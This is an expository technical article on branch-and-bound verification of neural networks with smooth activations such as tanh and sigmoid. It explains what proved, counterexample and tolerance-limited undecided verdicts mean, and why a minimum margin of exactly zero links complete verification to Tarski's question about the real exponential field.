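# Proved, violated or undecided: what the verdicts of tolerance-based neural network verification mean for safety

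## Specifications, margins and smooth networks

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing cannot do this because each test covers one input and the region holds infinitely many, so a failure can lie between any two tested inputs. The field grew around uses in which a single failure can have serious consequences, such as aircraft collision avoidance, driving and power grid control. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region and a requirement, and searches for either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region on which the network violates the requirement.

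In principle, verifiers can determine exactly whether some networks meet a specification. Other networks contain smooth functions that the usual methods only approximate. For these, a verifier computes lower and upper bounds on the number that decides whether the specification holds, and stops once the bounds are close enough. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no decision. The value of each result depends on what that number is and why the bounds may never meet.

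### Networks and their activations

A feedforward network sends its input x through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a fixed curve, the activation function σ, to every coordinate. With z₀ = x, layer k computes

yₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  zₖ = σ(yₖ).

The entries of yₖ, the inputs to σ, are called pre-activations. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron. The last layer leaves out σ. In a classifier, its output N(x) is a list of scores, one for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

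The most common activation in the verification literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), whose graph is two straight pieces that meet in a kink at zero. A network with only ReLU activations is piecewise linear. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) defines a piecewise linear network as one whose input region divides into polyhedra, on each of which the network is a linear function. This definition excludes smooth activations whose graphs have no straight segments. Examples are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which are both S-shaped, and GELU, which multiplies y by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y.

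### From a specification to a margin

A specification is the requirement in exact form. A typical one reads: the correct class c outscores every other class for all inputs within r of x₀. Here x₀ is some reference input, say a photograph, and X is the region of all inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most r. (Many papers write ε for this radius. The letter r avoids a clash with the tolerance ε, which comes in below.)

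The margin function turns the specification into a statement about one real number per input:

f(x) = N_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of N_j(x).

The margin f is positive exactly where class c scores higher than every other class. The minimum margin m* is the smallest value of f on X, and some input in X attains it because f is continuous and X is closed and bounded. The specification "f is positive on X" therefore holds exactly when m* > 0. If m* ≤ 0, the input that attains m* is a counterexample.

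*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example network with one input x and two hidden ReLU neurons, h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2x + 1). Its scores are 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 for class 0 and −h₁ + h₂ + 2 for class 1. Suppose that class 1 is correct and x₀ = 0. Subtracting the class 0 score from the class 1 score cancels h₂ and gives the margin f(x) = 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1). For r = 1 the margin is 1 throughout X, so m* = 1 and the specification holds. For r = 2 the input x = 2 has margin −2, so the specification fails. For r = 4/3 the two classes tie at x = 4/3, so m* = 0, and the specification fails because a tie does not count as outscoring. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a verifier for ReLU networks, instead counts a minimum of zero as safe.

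The minimum margin m* is a difference between scores, not a distance between inputs. In the example, m* is 1 at r = 1, yet the first failing input lies only 1/3 beyond the edge of the region. To work out from m* how far inputs may move, we also need some knowledge of how steeply f falls.

Requirements other than classification can also be written as margins. Bunel and colleagues take the minimum of the margins when several conditions must all hold, and the maximum when any one of them is enough. In control engineering, a standard way to prove that a system settles at its resting point is to find a function V of the system's state that falls at every step. The margin is then V now minus V one step later. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, gives examples.

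### Two bounds, and two words for reliability

Computing m* exactly is hard, so verifiers work with a lower bound L and an upper bound U, where L ≤ m* ≤ U. An upper bound is easy to find because m* cannot exceed the value of f at any input in X, and a search that follows the slope of f downhill usually finds a fairly small value. A lower bound is harder to compute because it must hold for every input in X.

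A verdict is sound if it is never wrong when a verifier gives it. "The specification holds" is sound when L > 0, and "the specification fails" is sound when the verifier has found an input in X with f ≤ 0. A program that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, so soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful. A verifier is complete if it reaches a definite verdict on every instance, given enough time. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a sound method as one with no false positives and a complete method as one with no false negatives. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, calls a verifier complete if its failure to verify guarantees that a counterexample exists. Complete verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable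 as networks grow.

### Enclosing a curve between two lines

L is hard to compute because the activations are nonlinear. If every σ were a straight line, f would be linear too, and its minimum would be easy to find. A relaxation replaces the curve of σ with a simpler region that contains it. A linear relaxation bounds the curve with one straight line below it and one above, over the interval of pre-activations that can occur.

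For pre-activations y from 0 to 1, tanh rises from 0 to about 0.76, flattening as it goes. The chord joining the curve's endpoints lies below it, and the tangent parallel to the chord lies above it, touching it near y = 0.53. These two lines bound a strip 0.082 high that contains the neuron's output for every pre-activation in the interval. Splitting the interval at 0.5 and drawing a new chord and tangent on each half gives strips 0.014 high on the left and 0.023 high on the right, so the bounds are tighter but still not exact.

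Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, built the method CROWN on this construction. Below zero, tanh and the sigmoid bend the other way, so the chord runs above the curve and the tangent below. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) identifies chord and tangent as the tightest bounding lines for the sigmoid on either side of zero. If an interval contains zero, the curve changes its bend inside it, so Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line through the left endpoint and tangent to the curve on the right. If the tangent point lies outside the interval, they use the chord instead. In many cases the tangent point can be chosen freely, and *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes an automated search for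 good ones.

To get from single neurons to f, the verifier works backwards from the output. It writes f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a weight is positive it substitutes the neuron's lower line, and where a weight is negative the upper line, so that the sum can only get smaller. That leaves an expression in the pre-activations, which are themselves weighted sums of the layer before, and the substitution repeats until only the input x remains:

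f(x) ≥ a·x + d for every x in X.

L is the smallest value of the right-hand side on X, which has the closed form a·x₀ − r(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + d. The lines depend on the pre-activation intervals, so the verifier computes those intervals first, treating each inner neuron as if it were an output. The method is fast enough that in 2018 Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. L is always a lower bound on m*, but it may lie well below m*. If L is negative while m* is positive, the relaxation alone leaves the question undecided.

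### Branch-and-bound

The standard remedy is branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on f over the whole region X. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by cutting X in half along some coordinate or by cutting the pre-activation interval of one neuron, and bounds each piece separately. It discards every piece whose lower bound is positive, since that piece can't contain a counterexample, and splits the rest again. It also evaluates f at promising inputs, which can lower U and may reveal a counterexample. The pieces together cover X, so the whole region is proved once every piece is. Until then, the smallest of their lower bounds serves as L. According to the α,β-CROWN tutorial, a graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of pieces at once.

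### Why ReLU splits come to an end

In a ReLU network, a natural place to cut is the kink at zero. ReLU returns a neuron's pre-activation unchanged if it is at least zero and returns zero otherwise, so the neuron is exactly linear on each side of the kink and needs no relaxation there.

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows the effect. Let s = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs range from −2 to 2, and let the margin be f = 5 − max(0, s) − max(0, −s). A crude relaxation that bounds each neuron separately lets both reach 4 at once and yields L = −3, which leaves the property undecided. But the two neurons can never be positive together. After a split at s = 0, f is exactly 5 − s where s ≥ 0 and 5 + s where s ≤ 0. The minimum is 1 on both sides, so L = m* = 1 after a single split.

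The same thing happens in larger networks after more splits. Once the verifier has fixed the side of the kink for every ReLU, the network reduces to a single linear map plus a constant (*Learning to Split*, 2025), and finding the minimum is a routine linear program. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ such patterns. That number can be astronomical, but it is finite, and branch-and-bound rarely has to visit every pattern. In an example from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), nine bound computations complete the proof for a network with four ReLUs and therefore up to sixteen patterns. Even the tie in the earlier example can be decided. With r = 4/3, splitting at x = 1 leaves f = 1 on one piece and f = 4 − 3x on the other, whose minimum is exactly zero at x = 4/3, so the verdict is certain apart from rounding errors.

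A smooth activation has no kink to cut at, but splitting its pre-activation interval still helps a good deal. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose the cutting point that minimises the total area between the bounding lines on the two sides. For tanh between 0 and 1, a cut in the middle reduces that area from 0.082 to 0.019. On one network with sine activations, their method raised the share of instances verified from 4% to 60%. No cut, however, produces a piece on which the bounds are exact. Where the curve bends in one direction only, the height of the strip between the bounding lines over an interval of width w is at most Mw²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of σ, about 0.77 for tanh. Each halving divides this limit by four. Ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 bring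 the limit below one ten-millionth, but the strip still has a positive height because tanh is not straight on any interval.

Hence Ferrari and colleagues state that branch-and-bound gives complete verifiers only for piecewise-linear activations, and Ugare and colleagues likewise say that splitting on tanh and sigmoid neurons does not give a complete verifier. The α,β-CROWN tutorial calls its branch-and-bound stage a "complete verifier" in general, although the tool also accepts tanh, sigmoid and GELU. For those activations, the term names a stage of the program and does not guarantee completeness. Exact verification is also harder in theory for smooth activations, where it falls outside the classical complexity classes, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes.

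### The tolerance

Smooth networks can still be verified when m* is positive. If m* is 0.3, the verifier completes the proof once the remaining relaxation error drops below 0.3, which takes finitely many splits as long as the error shrinks along with the pieces. A smaller positive m* requires more splits. If m* = 0, the lower bound may keep approaching zero without ever exceeding it. Because m* is unknown in advance, users cannot tell whether a long run will eventually produce a proof or continue forever.

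Branch-and-bound therefore needs a stopping rule. The user picks a small positive tolerance ε beforehand, and the search ends at the latest when U − L ≤ ε. Bunel and colleagues' general algorithm uses this rule, although ReLU networks don't require it. *E-Globe* also uses a tolerance for ReLU networks, to save time, and acknowledges that this makes its verifier formally incomplete. With smooth activations, the tolerance becomes necessary because the two bounds may never meet.

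The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of f, whose values in a classifier are differences between scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten doesn't change its classifications, but it makes every margin, including m*, ten times as large, so a tolerance of 0.01 becomes ten times as strict.

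## How branch-and-bound reaches one of three verdicts

With a tolerance ε, branch-and-bound can end in four ways: it finds a proof, finds a counterexample, narrows the gap between L and U to ε without finding either, or runs out of time or memory. The last two outcomes leave the specification undecided, but a user learns much more about m* when the gap narrows to ε than when time or memory runs out.

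### The loop and its exits

The verifier keeps a list of pieces that together cover X, with a lower bound on f for each piece. It also stores x̂, the tested input with the smallest margin so far.

```
input: margin function f, region X, tolerance ε > 0, budget

pieces ← {X}
L ← lower bound on f over X, from the relaxation
x̂ ← some input in X;  U ← f(x̂)

loop
    if L > 0:              return PROVED
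    if U ≤ 0:              return COUNTEREXAMPLE x̂
    if U − L ≤ ε:          return UNDECIDED (tolerance-limited), L, U, x̂
    if no budget remains:  return UNDECIDED (budget-limited), L, U, x̂

    take a piece P off the list and cut it in two
    compute a lower bound on f over each half; add both halves to the list
    test some inputs x in X; whenever f(x) < U, set x̂ ← x and U ← f(x)
    L ← smallest lower bound on the list
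```

The first two exits can't both apply, because L ≤ m* ≤ U. The gap test has to come after them. With ε = 0.02, a program that tested the gap first would report a run with L = 0.001 and U = 0.015 as undecided, even though the run has proved the property.

If a program discards each piece once it is proved, an empty list counts as a proof of the whole property. Every piece must be proved because a counterexample in any one of them violates the property. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states this in constraint-solver terms, where the original problem is satisfiable, meaning that a counterexample exists, if and only if at least one sub-problem is satisfiable.

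The general algorithm of Bunel and colleagues uses only the gap test and returns U as its estimate of the minimum. A positive U proves the specification only if it exceeds ε, since L may be as low as U − ε. For users who care only about the sign of m*, they describe a shortcut in which the algorithm starts with U at zero, discards every piece with a positive lower bound, and stops as soon as some input has a negative margin. A program that combined this shortcut with the gap test could stop once L reached −ε, even though pieces remained on the list and no tested input had produced the value U = 0.

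The input where the relaxation reaches its smallest value is a natural candidate for a counterexample, and the verifier tests it by running it through the real network. The test is needed because the relaxation lets each neuron output anything between its two bounding lines, so the candidate may violate the property only with neuron outputs that the network never produces. Such a candidate is called spurious. In the four-ReLU example from Ugare and colleagues, the first lower bound is −7 and the corresponding candidate is spurious, so the verifier splits the problem and tries again.

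### Why the gap closes

The loop is guaranteed to reduce U − L to ε only if the relaxation's lower bound for each piece approaches the true minimum of f on that piece as its intervals shrink. The bounding lines for tanh, sigmoid and GELU meet this condition because the strip between them gets thinner as the pre-activation interval narrows.

Suppose also that the verifier always splits the piece with the smallest lower bound, and that it has tested an input in that piece. Repeated halving can produce only finitely many pieces wider than any given width, so the verifier eventually picks a narrow one. Then L is the lower bound of this piece, and U is at most the value of f at the input tested there. L is close to the minimum of f on the piece by the assumption about the relaxation, and the tested value is close to that minimum because f is continuous. So U − L is small, and further splitting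 brings it below any ε the user has chosen.

If the verifier splits pre-activation intervals instead of the input region, the gap is certain to close only if the rule for choosing neurons eventually reaches every neuron that contributes to the relaxation error. GenBaB, the framework of Shi and colleagues, saves a good deal of computation by narrowing only the interval of the neuron it has just split and keeping the old intervals for all the others. The relaxation error at a neuron that is never split therefore stays the same.

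### What each verdict implies

A proof shows that the specification holds and, since L ≤ m*, that every input in X has a margin of at least L. This bound is usually pessimistic because the loop stops at the first positive L it finds. A run that ends with L = 0.001 could have an m* of 5. As Bunel and colleagues note, verification doesn't require the exact minimum, but a positive minimum is the margin by which the specification holds. To find that minimum, a user has to let the search continue after the proof.

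"Violated" is the easiest verdict to check, because anyone with the network can evaluate f at the counterexample x̂ without trusting the relaxation or the verifier's record of the pieces. But U = f(x̂) doesn't show how bad the worst failure is, since the minimum m* may be far lower.

For a tolerance-limited result we know that L ≤ 0 < U and U − L ≤ ε. Two short chains of inequalities follow:

m* ≥ L ≥ U − ε > −ε,

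m* ≤ U ≤ L + ε ≤ ε.

The minimum margin therefore lies above −ε and is at most ε. Only the lower limit is strict, because a margin of exactly zero counts as a failure. L and U narrow this range to an interval that contains zero and is no wider than ε. The verifier also returns x̂, an input that satisfies the specification by no more than ε, which engineers may want to examine whatever the value of m*.

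If the budget lasts until the gap has closed, branch-and-bound decides every case outside the undecided band, where m* lies further than ε from zero. If m* > ε, then L ≥ U − ε ≥ m* − ε > 0, which is a proof. If m* ≤ −ε, then U ≤ L + ε ≤ m* + ε ≤ 0, and x̂ is a counterexample.

A budget-limited result shows only that L ≤ m* ≤ U, and the gap may have any width. If a run stops with L = −4 and U = 2.5, the property could hold with a comfortable margin of 2 or fail badly. More time or a tighter relaxation may settle a budget-limited case. In a tolerance-limited case, the verifier stopped at the tolerance the user set, so the user has to choose a smaller ε. The search can then resume from the stored pieces.

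### One verdict, opposite truths

A network with one input and two tanh neurons is enough to show all three verdicts. Its output is

g(x) = tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(2x − 1),

the region X runs from −1 to 0.9, and the specification requires the output to stay below a limit c. The margin function is f(x) = c − g(x). This example is simple enough to solve by hand, because g(x) also equals 2 sinh 2 / (cosh 4x + cosh 2). The denominator is smallest at x = 0, so g peaks there at 1.5232, and m* = c − 1.5232. The verifier doesn't have this formula and must work with bounds.

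The crudest relaxation bounds each neuron by its smallest and largest outputs. On X, tanh(2x + 1) is at most 0.993 and tanh(2x − 1) is at least −0.995, so g ≤ 1.988. For c = 1.60, this gives L = −0.388, and the verifier has to split X. Splitting at the midpoint, −0.05, gives upper bounds on g of 1.711 on the left half and 1.793 on the right, which raises L to −0.193.

Suppose that after many more cuts the run has proved g ≤ 1.5314. Suppose also that it tests inputs only rarely, to save time, and that the midpoint of X is still the best one it has tried, with g(−0.05) = 1.5168. The gap is now 0.0146, which is below a tolerance of ε = 0.02. Changing c shifts f by a constant and leaves the bounds on g alone, so the same bounds serve for several limits:

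| Limit c | L | U | Verdict | True m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.0686 | 0.0832 | proved | 0.0768 |
| 1.53 | −0.0014 | 0.0132 | undecided | 0.0068 |
| 1.52 | −0.0114 | 0.0032 | undecided | −0.0032 |
| 1.50 | −0.0314 | −0.0168 | counterexample, x = −0.05 | −0.0232 |

The verdict is the same for c = 1.53, where the specification holds everywhere, and for c = 1.52, where it fails. With c = 1.52, every input between about −0.035 and 0.035, nearly 4% of the region, violates the limit. When |m*| is small, the worst violation is slight, but violations aren't necessarily rare.

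Other runs with the same tolerance would have decided both cases. One such run repeatedly halves the input interval, tests the midpoint of every piece and uses the chord-and-tangent lines for tanh. After four rounds of halving, the pieces near the peak are 0.119 wide, and each pre-activation varies by 0.2375 over a piece. By the limit Mw²/8, each strip is at most 0.0054 high. The relaxed bound on g is a straight line on each piece, so it is largest at one end, where g is at most 1.5168. Adding the heights of two strips to this value gives a bound just below 1.528, which proves the specification for c = 1.53. One of the midpoints is x = 0.0094, where g is 1.5230, so this input violates the specification for c = 1.52.

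Inside the band, the verdict depends on which inputs the verifier tests and how much each split raises the lower bound. Better testing can even prevent a proof. If the run for c = 1.53 tests x = 0 early, U falls to its lowest possible value, 0.0068. The gap test is then met as soon as L reaches −0.0132, so the verifier may stop well before L turns positive. With a higher U, the gap stays above the tolerance for longer, which gives the verifier more time to complete the proof.

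The order of splitting matters for the same reason, and it differs between tools. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the standard scheme, in which the verifier takes sub-problems from a queue in the order they arose. E-Globe takes the sub-problem with the smallest lower bound first. Several of the older tools that Bunel and colleagues reviewed work through all the sub-problems without any priority. GenBaB processes sub-problems in batches and adjusts the batch size to the graphics processor's memory, so two machines may explore the same problem in different orders.

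### Verifiers without a gap test

Many verifiers for smooth networks have no tolerance and run until they succeed or time runs out. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) introduced an early one, VeriNet, for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. For each wrong class, VeriNet uses a linear-programming solver to check whether the relaxed network could give that class the higher score. If the solver finds such an input, VeriNet runs it through the real network. If the input is spurious, VeriNet starts a search from it that follows the slope of f downhill. VeriNet splits a neuron only if this search also fails. It splits a ReLU at zero and an S-shaped activation at the point where the output is halfway between its values at the two ends of the interval.

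The downhill search alone found almost all the failures. In tests on three ReLU networks that classify handwritten digits, VeriNet identified 453 unsafe cases. It found a counterexample for each in under a second and had to split in only one of them. Proofs took longer, and 81 cases were still undecided after an hour.

Henriksen and Lomuscio claim completeness only for ReLU networks. Their theorem states that if a ReLU network meets its specification, VeriNet can prove this within some finite time limit. The 81 open cases are consistent with the theorem, since an hour may be too short. For sigmoid and tanh networks they claim only soundness, which means that if VeriNet returns "safe", no counterexample exists, barring rounding errors, which they acknowledge. When VeriNet times out on a tanh network, the user cannot tell whether m* is close to zero or the problem is just large.

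VeriNet also returns "underflow" when it has split every neuron and still can't decide because of limited numerical precision. As with a budget-limited result, the gap may have any width, but more time won't help. The comparison tool Neurify returned many underflows on a network with 4,804 ReLUs. It began splitting at the later, fully connected layers and skipped the earlier convolutional ones, so part of the relaxation error remained. At the largest perturbation, Neurify found 12 counterexamples among 50 images and returned underflow for the other 38. VeriNet found 19 and left 31 undecided.

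GenBaB handles a wider range of activations and is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2023 and 2024 verification competitions. Its loop succeeds when no pieces remain and fails if it times out. It has no gap test. In the experiments, Shi and colleagues ran an attack before the splitting began, searching for inputs that make the network fail. They removed every instance that this attack refuted or that the basic CROWN bounds already proved, kept up to 100 of the rest for each network, and allowed 300 seconds per instance.

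Splitting helps verify more instances, but it helps less as networks grow. On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, it raised the number of verified instances from 4 to 60 out of 100. With 200 neurons per layer the number rose from 2 to 35, and with 500 it rose from 4 to 22. On a tanh network with four layers of 100 neurons, the number rose from 25 to 49, but on one with six layers it rose only from 6 to 10.

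The 40 instances that GenBaB left open on the smallest sine network are all budget-limited. Some may satisfy the specification by a wide margin, and others may fail at inputs the attack missed. A gap test wouldn't have proved any more of them, but it could have separated near-ties from cases that need more computation, which a timeout alone doesn't do.

Verification can decide every instance of a realistic problem. Shi and colleagues also tested a benchmark in which a network receives the power demands on an electricity grid and outputs an operating plan for the power plants. The specification requires the plan to respect physical limits. The attack refuted one of the 23 instances and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 proved without splitting.

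Proofs and counterexamples can also be checked against each other. An earlier study reported verifying 96 of 100 images on a nine-layer sigmoid network. Shi and colleagues' attack showed that any sound verifier could prove at most 92. If both studies used the same images and perturbations, at least four of the reported proofs must be wrong.

### A verifier that stops at a gap

E-Globe, the ReLU verifier of Li and colleagues, comes closest to the loop above. It returns "safe" when L is positive, "unsafe" when U is negative, and otherwise the remaining interval once U − L ≤ ε. Li and colleagues write that every result comes with an interval no wider than ε, but their loop also stops after a fixed number of rounds, when the interval can still be wider. A user has to check the interval's width to tell whether an undecided run reached the tolerance or ran out of rounds.

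The printed pseudocode updates L with the larger of the two halves' lower bounds, which is probably a slip. If one half has a lower bound of 0.3 and the other −1, the program would return "safe" even though the second half may contain a counterexample. L should be the smallest lower bound among the open pieces, as in the algorithm of Bunel and colleagues. The line-by-line explanation in the E-Globe paper's appendix bases the update on all remaining pieces, which fits this rule.

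The unusual part of E-Globe is how it finds U. Instead of an ordinary attack, it solves an optimisation problem that contains the network itself. For each ReLU with pre-activation z, the problem has two numbers p and q, neither of them negative, with

z = p − q and p·q = 0.

Since p or q must be zero, p equals max(0, z), the exact output of the ReLU. Numerical solvers have difficulty with a product that must be exactly zero, so Li and colleagues recommend a softened condition, p·q ≤ κ, with κ between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. They say this changes U by less than 10⁻⁵ but don't derive the figure.

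The figure is plausible for a neuron far from its kink. At z = 1 and κ = 10⁻⁵, p can exceed the true output by about 10⁻⁵. At z = 0, however, the softened condition allows p = q = √κ, about 0.003, while the true output is zero. Later layers can magnify this error. Li and colleagues found fewer than five neurons this close to the kink in most of their 100 test cases, and never more than ten. But because the solver is minimising f, it tends to use any slack to make f look smaller.

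The solver might therefore report a margin of −0.002 at an input whose real margin is +0.001. To avoid a false "unsafe", the verifier should keep only the input x from the solver's answer, run it through the actual network, and use f(x) as U. If f(x) ≤ 0, the counterexample is genuine. If not, f(x) is still a valid upper bound, whatever the value of κ. The check requires only one evaluation of the network.

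In experiments on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, E-Globe's upper bounds averaged 0.003 above the true minimum for r = 0.03, compared with 0.204 for a standard attack. Li and colleagues report that E-Globe obtained an upper bound in every case, while the attack did so in only 42% of cases for r = 0.03 and 21% for r = 0.01. The attack's percentages are too low, because they include only cases where it found a counterexample, and f at any tested input is an upper bound on m*. The attack was also much faster, taking about 0.002 seconds per image, while E-Globe took up to 30 seconds on problems of moderate size.

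The lower bound, L, was the bottleneck. On ten images of handwritten digits with r = 0.1, the best lower bounds without splitting were on average 35.5 below the true minimum, while E-Globe's upper bounds were 0.43 above it. Once the search began, the gap between the bounds narrowed almost entirely because L rose.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the tolerance on one hard instance, which an exact method needed more than 2,000 seconds to solve. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1, and E-Globe's speed advantage grew rapidly with ε. But a larger ε also widens the undecided band. At ε = 1, the verifier may stop without a decision whenever the smallest difference between the scores is within 1 of zero. The test measured running time on a single instance, so it doesn't show how often E-Globe ends undecided.

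## Why some cases stay undecided at every tolerance

After a tolerance-limited result, a verifier can settle the specification with a small enough ε, given enough time, unless m* is exactly zero. In that case, the specification stays undecided however small ε is.

### A minimum margin of exactly zero

A small change to the earlier tanh example produces this case. There, the output g(x) = tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(2x − 1) had to stay below a fixed limit c. Suppose that a third neuron now supplies the limit. Its input weight is zero and its bias is 1, so it outputs tanh 1 for every x, and the last layer doubles it:

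f(x) = 2 tanh 1 − tanh(2x + 1) + tanh(2x − 1).

Since g peaks at g(0) = 2 tanh 1, the margin is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else, so m* = 0.

A person can see that f(0) = 0 from the identity tanh(−1) = −tanh 1. A program that only evaluates tanh numerically cannot prove this, because tanh 1 has infinitely many decimal places. Even if the program computes 0, the true value may be a tiny non-zero number that was rounded to 0. With twelve digits, the program can show that f(0) lies within about 10⁻¹² of zero. More digits narrow this interval, but it still extends to both sides of zero.

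The same difficulty affects any verifier that learns about m* only from brackets L < m* < U, however narrow it can make them. Suppose that m* = 0 and that the verifier decides after finitely many brackets. Each bracket extends to both sides of zero, so all of them contain both t and −t for some small t > 0. The same brackets would be correct for a network with m* = t or m* = −t, and would lead to the same decision. That decision would be wrong for one of these networks, because the specification holds when m* = t and fails when m* = −t. A verifier of this kind that is never wrong therefore can't decide the case m* = 0.

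The stopping condition for counterexamples, U ≤ 0, rarely helps. To meet it, the verifier would have to test the exact input where f reaches its minimum, whose coordinates may have no finite decimal expansion, and prove that f is exactly zero there.

A margin of exactly zero would be very unlikely if weights were random, but a specification can force one. In the control example, V has to fall at every step. The state doesn't move at the resting point, so the margin there is zero however good the controller is. Engineers can avoid this by excluding a small neighbourhood of the resting point from X.

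### Positive or non-negative

Changing the specification from "f is positive" to "f is non-negative" reverses the correct answer at m* = 0, because a minimum of zero now satisfies the specification. The verifier still can't reach that answer from approximations, because it would have to show that L ≥ 0, and L stays below zero while any relaxation or rounding error remains. It therefore lacks a proof, whereas under the original wording it lacked a counterexample. The argument with t and −t applies to both specifications. It doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because exact arithmetic on fractions can establish that a minimum is zero, as in the tie at r = 4/3.

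Rewriting strict inequalities as non-strict ones doesn't help either. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, do this by adding an input s with 0 < s ≤ 1. An output y is positive exactly when y − s ≥ 0 for some such s. The distinction between positive and non-negative now depends on excluding s = 0, because a verifier that included it would only be checking whether y ≥ 0.

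### Halving the tolerance

A user who doesn't know how small m* is can let a program lower the tolerance automatically:

```
ε ← starting tolerance
loop
    run branch-and-bound with tolerance ε, from the stored pieces
    if the result is PROVED or COUNTEREXAMPLE: return it
    ε ← ε / 2
```

If each run can continue until it reaches its tolerance, the halving loop stops by the time ε falls below the absolute value of m*, because m* then lies outside the undecided band. If m* = 0 and the verifier relies on approximations, every round ends undecided and the loop never stops. The program must also raise the precision of its arithmetic as ε shrinks, or rounding errors will eventually exceed the tolerance.

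If the loop starts at ε = 0.02 in the tanh example with a fixed limit, 11 halvings of ε are always enough for a proof when c = 1.5232, where m* is about 0.0000117. When c = 1.523188, m* is about −0.00000031, and 16 halvings are always enough for a counterexample. If the third neuron replaces the fixed limit, the loop runs forever.

No number of undecided rounds proves that m* = 0, but sometimes a mathematical argument can rule out an endless run. With a fixed limit, m* = c − 2 tanh 1, which is zero only if tanh 1 = c/2. For a rational c (a ratio of whole numbers), m* = 0 would make tanh 1 rational, and so also e² = (1 + tanh 1)/(1 − tanh 1). But e² is irrational, which no numerical approximation could show, so the loop halts for every rational c.

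### Tarski's question

Exact methods work with formulas instead of approximations. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, trace the relevant question to the logician Alfred Tarski. In a 1951 publication, he proved that an algorithm can determine the truth of any statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for all" and "there is". Such an algorithm can handle a minimum of exactly zero. For example, it can prove that the smallest value of x² − 2x + 1 is 0.

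Tarski also asked whether an algorithm still exists when the statements may contain the exponential function eˣ. Nobody has found the answer, and it matters for verification because sigmoid and tanh are built from exponentials. The equation z = tanh(y) is equivalent to

z · (eʸ + e⁻ʸ) = eʸ − e⁻ʸ,

and z = σ(y), for the sigmoid, is equivalent to z · (eʸ + 1) = eʸ. Substituting these equations for the neurons turns "some input in X violates the specification" into a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. An algorithm for such statements would therefore be a complete verifier for sigmoid and tanh networks. GELU doesn't fit this translation because its formula contains an integral of an exponential.

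In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true for real numbers. The conjecture concerns n real numbers a₁, …, aₙ whose rational multiples add up to zero only if every multiple is zero. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials, there are always n that satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients except the trivial one. Roughly, the only algebraic relations between exponentials are those that follow from rules such as eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ.

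Schanuel's conjecture is open for n larger than 1. The case n = 1 is a nineteenth-century theorem, which implies that e² is irrational. Nobody knows whether e raised to the power e is irrational, and networks with several hidden layers produce nested exponentials like this. In *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still assume Schanuel's conjecture, without proof, to derive a result about the common zeros of two exponential functions.

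Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm tests whether a polynomial p in x₁, …, xₙ and their exponentials is zero anywhere. On a closed and bounded region, this is the zero-margin problem again, since p has a zero exactly when the minimum of p² is zero. Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if and only if a weaker form of Schanuel's conjecture holds.

Berarducci and Gallinaro give a new proof of the conditional result, and it leads to a verifier that is simple to describe. Assuming the conjecture, they show that a few kinds of axioms are enough to prove or disprove every statement about the real numbers with exponentiation. These axioms are the rules of an ordered field, the existence of a least upper bound for every bounded, non-empty set that a formula can define, and the requirements that the exponential function equal its own derivative and be 1 at zero.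 A program could generate all proofs from these axioms until it found one of the specification or of its negation. This would be far too slow to use, but every verdict would be sound even if the conjecture were false, because the axioms are true of the real numbers. Only the guarantee that the program always finds a proof, including when m* = 0, depends on the conjecture.

### From a complete verifier back to Tarski

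Tarski's question still arises for methods that work only for neural networks, if those networks may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU(y) = ln(ReLU(y) + 1). Isac and colleagues prove that verification of these networks is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is, so a complete verifier for them would settle Tarski's question.

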